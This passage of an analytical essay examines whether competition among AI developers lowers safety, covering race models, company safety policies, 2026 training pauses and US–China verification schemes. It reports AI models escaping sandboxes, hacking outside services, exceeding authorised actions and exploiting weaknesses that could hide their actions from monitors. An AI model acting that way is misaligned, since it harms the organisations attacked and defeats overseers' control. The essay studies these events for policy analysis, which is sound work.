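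Judging by the reported standard error, the odds ratio for this effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.7. In the preregistered statistical model, it is only 1.33, just short of statistical significance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent reaction to the opponent may be a difference between pairs.

The evidence about race position is weaker still, and the paper's title overstates its results. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these cases shows no clear effect.

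The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. A reckless player put only their own earnings at risk, whereas in Gan's model a catastrophe ruins everyone. The players were members of the public competing for a £2 prize, with no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about.

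Still, the reaction to an opponent's last move is what one would expect in a trust dilemma, and it fits Askell and colleagues' account of companies that cut safety because others do. If this reaction holds up in an experiment designed to test it, showing developers that their rivals are being careful might reduce recklessness more than raising the penalty for it, since raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent had no effect in this game.

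### When racing follows

Competition can lower safety in every model, but only under particular assumptions. In the table, "racing" includes choosing an unsafe option to gain speed.

| What matters | Racing follows if | Racing does not follow if | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster | It is smaller than the growth firms give up by slowing down together | It is larger than the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone; in between, either can happen | Fudenberg and Koh |
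| Detection of secret progress, at intermediate risk | It comes too late to deter cheating | It comes early and firms trust each other to keep pacing | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Prize for arriving first | It is large and depends strongly on speed | It does not depend on speed, and the danger is high | Gan |
| Who accepts the limit | One company | Every company, with a rule that binds them | Gan |
| Effect of delay | Safety research learns little from it, so even a common rule would not slow development | Safety research learns a lot from it, and a common rule is in force | Gan |
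| Risk in a short race, with unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast | It is below 78%; racing harms the developers themselves only above 33% | It is above 78% | Cimpeanu and colleagues |
| Hostility between states | They are highly hostile and the one behind is capable | They are moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, and it has not caught up | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |

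## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing competition. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each slowed some of their work for safety reasons, although no common rule required their rivals to do the same. Anyone who claims that competition lowers safety has to explain both the withdrawn promise and the slowdowns.

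### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" for the change. It argues that the overall risk from AI depends on several developers, so a pause by one could make the world less safe. The others would carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

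Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had earlier presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments. Promises to delay now appear in an appendix on competitors, which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The appendix mainly concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

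| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
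| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to spend its lead on safety if it is ahead, as the leader in the Oxford model does, and to be careful if its competitors are demonstrably careful, like a developer in a trust dilemma. But the appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The promise to match careful competitors also requires strong evidence about all of them, so one careless or secretive company is enough to suspend it. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

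The change shows that competition affected what a developer was willing to promise, but it is weaker evidence about how safe the developer's models are. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a race to the bottom, not reporting one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A company that had simply grown tired of an expensive promise might also use its rivals as an excuse. Around the same time, though, Anthropic accepted the loss of Pentagon business to keep two limits on how its models could be used, so it was not giving up every limit that cost it money.

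Anthropic also had scientific reasons for loosening its rules. It wrote that nobody could yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, or which safeguards would then be enough. It had already stopped relying on pre-specified tests in October 2024, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A company without rivals might also have loosened its rules, but it would have had no reason to make delay depend on the size of its lead. That part of the policy is therefore the best evidence that competition influenced it.

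Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. The reports could help rivals see how careful Anthropic is, which in a trust dilemma would give them a reason to be careful too.

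### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions:

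- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still links to this page as the company's framework, though OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

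The reasoning behind the clause is better for some dangers than for others. If a careless rival has already released a model that helps people write malicious software, criminals who use it would gain little from a second one, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent little harm. The danger might instead be that a model escapes its own developer's control. If each careless developer runs an independent 10 per cent risk of this, the total risk is 10 per cent with one such developer and 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) with two. OpenAI would therefore add 9 points to the risk by being careless too, almost as much as the 10 points it would add if the rival were careful.

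The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but doesn't show that it has done so. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which is useful because outsiders can then object. But every other developer would also learn from the announcement that OpenAI had become less careful, and those with similar clauses might then relax their own requirements.

When OpenAI introduced the clause, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Those reports describe testing before 2026, and OpenAI has changed its procedures a great deal since. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

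### The pauses and delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

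OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a training method that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not stop all research, training or products, according to *Pacing our model development*.

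A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

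Two of OpenAI's rivals also slowed down. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

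| Restraint | Trigger | Before or after an incident? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | The Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra | After | The pause ended by 18 August |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | The same | After | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training | Probably the breaches of three organisations | After, judging by the dates | The pause lasted several weeks |
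| Meta's delay of Muse | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's access to the internet | After | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Before any release, but after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI still cited the decision on 18 November |

These companies accepted delays while their competitors could carry on. In a strict prisoner's dilemma they would not have done so, since going faster is the better choice whatever the others do. But the delays were short. As a rough guide, waiting alone for two weeks would reduce a company's expected payoff by about 1.3 per cent in Gan's race scenario. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because much of its research continued.

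Most of the pauses followed an incident, when lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers become more threatening, so even a company that cares only about profit might pause. These pauses are weak evidence against underinvestment in safety, which concerns the care developers take before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company based it on its own tests.

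Before the attack, according to OpenAI, its automated monitors concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. The company has since required them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

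OpenAI estimates that this requires roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. The company could presumably have put much of the same protection in place before July. Needing that much extra computing power is a handicap in a race, so the delay is consistent with the claim about competition, but it is equally consistent with an honest misjudgement. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the attack showed why it should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model.

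### What has resumed since October

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September, and during the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

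OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had slowed down in response to the pause and relied on public statements would have waited another three weeks while OpenAI trained. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make it more tempting to abandon a mutual slowdown.

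The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, described several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI took 11 days because the work required no more or because it thought it could not take longer.

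The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some of the restraint outlasted the pauses. In its November account, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It also conceded that its requirements slow releases. If rivals keep releasing models on their usual schedule, the policy will put OpenAI at a growing disadvantage, and its response would be better evidence of how competition affects developers than any of the pauses so far.

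### Calls for a common rule

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

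More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a separate open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. This is a more modest request than asking for a pause. It assumes that governments could not yet run a pacing scheme well because they lack the means to check what developers are doing.

Companies facing a collective action problem can be expected to race and ask for rules at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, each does best to keep moving fast until both are under the same rule, and to ask for that rule in the meantime. Amodei's three steps fit this pattern. Anthropic adopted alone the step that slows it down little, and asked for others to join it in the steps that could make it fall behind. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI made a similar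 case, asking for global standards partly because they would help solve collective action problems.

Critics have another explanation. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their "rents", the extra profits they earn because they face too little competition. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also benefit the leading developer by preserving its position.

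Both explanations could be true of the same company, because a rule can both reduce a shared danger and keep out competitors. The details of companies' requests are more informative than the fact that they make them. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers have to prove their systems safe, and that these bodies try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A company that wanted only to keep out start-ups would be unlikely to suggest this. OpenAI wants discussions of standards to cover open models, which anyone can download, as well as closed ones like its own. Open models compete with its products but may also be dangerous, so this request fits either explanation.

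A company also risks little by supporting a rule that is unlikely to pass. It would be more convincing if a leading company backed a limit that hurt it more than its rivals, such as a cap on the largest training runs that exempted companies behind the frontier.

### How much developers spend on safety

If competition makes companies neglect safety, the neglect might be visible in their budgets, but the available figures measure different things. Several of the figures below come from Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to his paper on races.

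| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 5% | The share of computing power that Gan assumes a lab gives to safety research |
| 20% | OpenAI's pledge in 2023 to superintelligence alignment, as a share of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years |
| About 20% | The cost of OpenAI's new monitoring, as a share of the computing power used to run the models being monitored |
| At least 33% | The share of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues said in 2024 should go to safety and ethical use |
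| At least 73% | The share of one frontier lab's spending on computing power in 2026 that did not go to serving paying customers |

None of these figures measures the share of a developer's total spending that goes to safety. The 73 per cent would include safety research, but also all the lab's work to make its models more capable. OpenAI's pledge was for a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the company grows. If a developer with 100 chips reserves 20 for safety, the reserve is 20 per cent of its chips, but it falls to 5 per cent once the developer has 400.

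Even an accurate figure for the share of spending that goes to safety would not show whether companies underinvest, because that depends on what they would choose if they could decide together. A company that spends 5 per cent underinvests only if the industry would jointly choose a higher share, such as 25 per cent. Competition can also increase the danger without changing the share. In Gan's model of a race, developers give safety the same share whether they race or follow a common rule, and racing is more dangerous only because they build more capable systems sooner.

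It is also hard to compare how much of their research developers devote to safety, because some safety research makes models more capable too, as when better training makes a model follow instructions more reliably. A company that wanted to look responsible could count all such work as safety, while a stricter company might count none of it, so two developers with identical research programmes could report very different shares.

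Gan's paper also shows that a developer can increase its safety work without delaying new capabilities if it takes the computing power from its customers, by serving them less or with weaker models. In his scenario, customers lose about 2.1 months' worth of the service they would normally receive during the takeoff period. If the developer uses that computing power for safety, and uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower.

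A developer could therefore make its AI much safer and still keep pace in the race for capability. But it would lose revenue, and customers who received less might go to a rival. The model has only one developer, and a regulator decides how that developer divides its computing power, so it cannot show whether a competing company would accept the loss. If companies neglect this option, the cause could be competition for customers, even when nobody is racing to build the most capable model first.

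### What experts expect from competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk in their own field was likely to be by 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

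Competition between developers or states scored 3.49, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as the collapse of democratic norms. The chance fell to about 7 per cent if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the same efforts lowered it from 21 to 12 per cent.

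These answers show that many experts take competition seriously, but not whether it lowers safety. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as competition that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so anyone who rated it had to assume that causal link. The drop to 7 per cent is also hard to interpret because the survey did not specify what the practical efforts would be. One expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few voluntary standards.

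The experts seemed less worried about competition when asked to pick three concerns out of all 24 risks. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Competition may have missed the top five partly because people think of it as a cause of other harms and prefer to name the harms themselves.

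Saeri and colleagues interpret the results as a collective action problem. The survey gives some evidence of an externality, because the experts judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible. But a monopoly could also impose risks on the public. The experts mentioned race pressures in their comments, but their beliefs about developers don't establish how developers would behave without rivals.

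### Separating competition from other causes

Other explanations for careless development would apply even to a company with no rivals. One is optimism. A developer that thinks an accident is very unlikely will see little point in guarding against one until it happens, and will then become more careful. OpenAI's conduct after July looks much like this. Another is scientific uncertainty, because a company cannot adopt a safeguard that nobody knows how to build or run a test that nobody has designed. Anthropic gave this as a reason for making its policy less specific.

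The remaining explanation is weak liability. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If those organisations cannot recover their losses, OpenAI has too little reason to prevent the next incident, even without competition from Anthropic and Google. Saeri and colleagues write that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to protect the public, and that comparable arrangements for AI are at an early stage or do not exist.

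These causes can also reinforce competition. A company under pressure to release a model has a motive to believe optimistic forecasts, and it can more easily skip a test that nobody can prove works. So the blame may be impossible to divide precisely. Researchers should still be able to find out whether competition makes a difference, because only competition would lead a developer to change its behaviour when its rivals' position changes and nothing else does.

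Researchers could check whether competition shortens testing by comparing the length of companies' tests with rivals' release dates. Suppose a company normally tests a model for eight weeks, but for only five when a competitor has just released a better one. Better testing methods might explain some of the difference. If testing of a similar product without close competitors fell from eight weeks to seven over the same period, competition would probably explain only two of the three weeks. Researchers would need to know how long and how thoroughly companies test each model, which companies rarely disclose in comparable form. Internal records of why managers shortened a particular test would be more direct evidence.

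Anthropic's policy could provide another check on whether competition shortens testing. The company has promised to delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead. If it gained such a lead and then tested for longer, while the law and the science stayed the same, competition would be the obvious reason it had tested for less time before. However, Anthropic would decide for itself whether its lead was significant, so outside evaluators would have to see how far ahead it was.

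Evidence of this kind would show that competition shortens testing, but to show underinvestment, researchers would also need to know whether the companies would jointly choose longer tests. Their public support for pacing suggests that some would, though they have given up little for it so far. Their response to a binding rule would be stronger evidence. If companies that had called for longer tests helped to enforce the rule once it covered everyone, competition had probably kept them from testing longer. If they lobbied for exemptions, they were probably already testing about as much as they wanted to.

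## Whether failure over weapons predicts failure over frontier AI

If Hinton is right that no great power will give up autonomous weapons, this would be bad news for frontier AI safety only if limits on the two depend on much the same things. A government that limits autonomous weapons has to restrain its own army, and will usually want its enemies to restrain theirs. To make frontier AI safer, it can start with the companies inside its borders, which it can inspect and fine without another state's agreement.

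### Five points of comparison

| | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | Many states and firms, some with small budgets | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Frontier AI |
| Visibility | Software inside a drone | Chips and data centres | Frontier AI, while a model is in training |
| Military value of breaking a limit | Proven, but seldom decisive alone | Uncertain, possibly decisive | Autonomous weapons |
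| Who suffers from a failure | Mostly people near the target | Possibly everyone, including the developer's own country | Frontier AI, if leaders believe in the danger |
| Verification | Inspectors would have to read code, which its owner can change | Inspectors can count chips | Frontier AI, for a while |

The number of developers is small only at the frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, though this figure follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it. If methods spread anything like this easily, many more companies will eventually be able to build what only a few can build today, and a limit on that level of capability would have to cover them all.

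Frontier AI is also easier to detect during training than afterwards. A company needs a great many chips to train a frontier model, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. After training, someone can copy the model onto a disk and run it on far fewer chips. States therefore have a better chance of controlling how developers make the most capable models than of controlling who uses them later.

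The military value of frontier AI is the strongest point in the pessimists' favour. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a superintelligent system would speed up all later military innovation. It might produce a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, or a way to find every nuclear submarine. In the extreme case, its owner would gain a "strategic monopoly", and rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. An army that gives up autonomous drones loses much less. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts the extreme case, because rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But leaders act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

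States could have more reason to restrain frontier AI than autonomous weapons, because of who suffers when each goes wrong. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the victims are mostly other people, so the state that built it has only a moderate reason to hold back. If a developer loses control of a superintelligent system, its own country suffers too. A government that takes this danger seriously is in the trust dilemma, and wants restraint as long as its rivals also show it, but one that thinks the danger is imaginary considers only what it could gain from the system.

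Frontier AI looks easier to restrain on four of the five points, but counting points is misleading because a large enough military advantage could outweigh the rest. Governments' actions so far are a better guide than the count.

### Where governments have acted

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, at the expense of Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies. The best Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

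The controls do not fully cut off Chinese companies' access to chips. A company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. The Commerce Department tried to close this route on 16 November 2026. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. There are also allegations of smuggling.

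Politics also weakens the controls. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. Trump told reporters that nobody wants to insult China just before visiting it. He has also suggested selling China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

Export controls are poor evidence that states can restrain themselves, because the United States is using its power to limit a rival and keep its own lead. The controls may also make a later agreement harder. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. American sales records don't cover chips that China makes for itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

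The European Union gives better evidence of restraint, since its rules apply to companies in its own market. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

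These powers count against Hinton's inference, because they come from the same Act that exempts armies. European legislators regulated frontier models even though they could not, or would not, regulate weapons. But the powers are new, and the Commission has yet to show how it will use them against a large American company. They also do little about a model that its developer never offers in Europe, and some of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

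American states have moved in a similar direction. A 2025 California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit, in which an outsider would check whether a company follows its published rules. Few European countries or American states have a leading frontier developer to lose, though California has several.

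### What Washington has refused

The American federal government has the most power over frontier developers but has asked less of them. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that these include an external auditor and a board committee.

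The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, so a company that found the safeguards too expensive could abandon them without breaking any law. A bad audit could still embarrass a company or alarm its investors, and in a trust dilemma a good one might reassure its rivals if they could see the results. Earlier in the year the administration had tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work for keeping two limits on its models, but the Accord contains no comparable penalty for a company that drops its limits.

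Trump has also rejected international limits in principle. In November, he told a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI or anything else that would control or stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In the same speech, he described AI as almost entirely good and urged great care with its few bad elements.

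Trump's words suggest a lack of will more clearly than anything American diplomats said in Geneva about weapons. He ruled out regulation without mentioning verification, whereas a government that feared only cheating would ask for better ways to verify compliance. But a speech doesn't commit a government to a position in treaty talks, and his own officials were preparing to discuss AI risks with China.

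### The dialogue with China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the governments promise another exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

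UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides then settled on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. Both articles appeared before the 27th, so neither shows whether officials met as planned.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to involve a human in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without one. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would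 work or be monitored. If a commander need only approve an operation as a whole, an army could keep all its autonomous weapons. That week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on such weapons.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it doesn't limit anyone's AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. He thinks it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A channel would help only if the two sides agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

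Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a modest step, but shared tests would make it easier to agree later on what a dangerous model is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. A lead can therefore encourage discussion of risks while making a binding limit less attractive.

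### How inspectors could check a limit on computing power

If Washington and Beijing did want a limit, they would have to be able to check it. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project called Plan A. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause:

- each country declares its computing power
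- inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres
- training takes place only in audited clusters of chips
- research is open to outside view.

Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country had bought or made, as well as how many it declared. If a country has 100,000 chips and declares 90,000, inspectors who visit only the declared buildings will find everything in order. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking shipments and inventories, and building chips that can report their location. They want these measures mainly to keep chips away from terrorists, but the same records would help inspectors. Audits of the clusters deal with a different kind of cheating, in which a country declares its chips honestly and then secretly uses them for forbidden training.

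All of this is easier than checking a drone's software, but it has to happen fast enough for the other country to respond. Gan supposes that both countries pause and the follower then secretly resumes. The follower is only six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If the leader finds out within those 12 months, it can restart while still ahead.

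This window shrinks while both countries honor the pause, because they keep installing chips and, in the model, their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months.

Gan then calculates when a country would gain from cheating. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a kept agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the rival answers too late is worth 3.2. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival resumes racing in time. Cheating brings no expected gain once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

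As the window shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating faster to keep that chance at 32 per cent, and faster detection costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from the agreement over an open race. The table applies Gan's formulas at four dates.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Cost to each country | Can the agreement hold? |
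|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 5.6% | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 1.80 | No |

The agreement can therefore last 18.9 months, while Plan A needs it to last 60. It could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, the limit would rise to 25.5 months, because the agreement would be worth more to them and cheating would be worth less.

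The result is worse for closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start, which would cost more than either country gains. One remedy is to limit new chips as well as their use, since the window shrinks only because computing power grows. Both countries would then lose whatever civilian work those chips could have done.

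### What the clock leaves out

The figure of 18.9 months depends on illustrative payoffs, so it should not be read as a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. The model also includes only the resources that monitoring would use. A government may worry more about what inspectors would learn, which would shorten the agreement or prevent it.

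A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A government that insisted on detecting nine cheats in ten before they caught up would need monitoring that costs about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Generals who plan for the worst case may well insist on a similar detection rate.

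The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that losing the lead during the pause is decisive. In the main scenario, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still reach the end of the takeoff period first, because it develops AI much faster once it restarts. If finishing first is what matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

The benefits of a pause depend just as much on the assumptions. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent. But these figures hold only if the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent. In that case, pausing together helps little unless the second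 country also becomes much more careful.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

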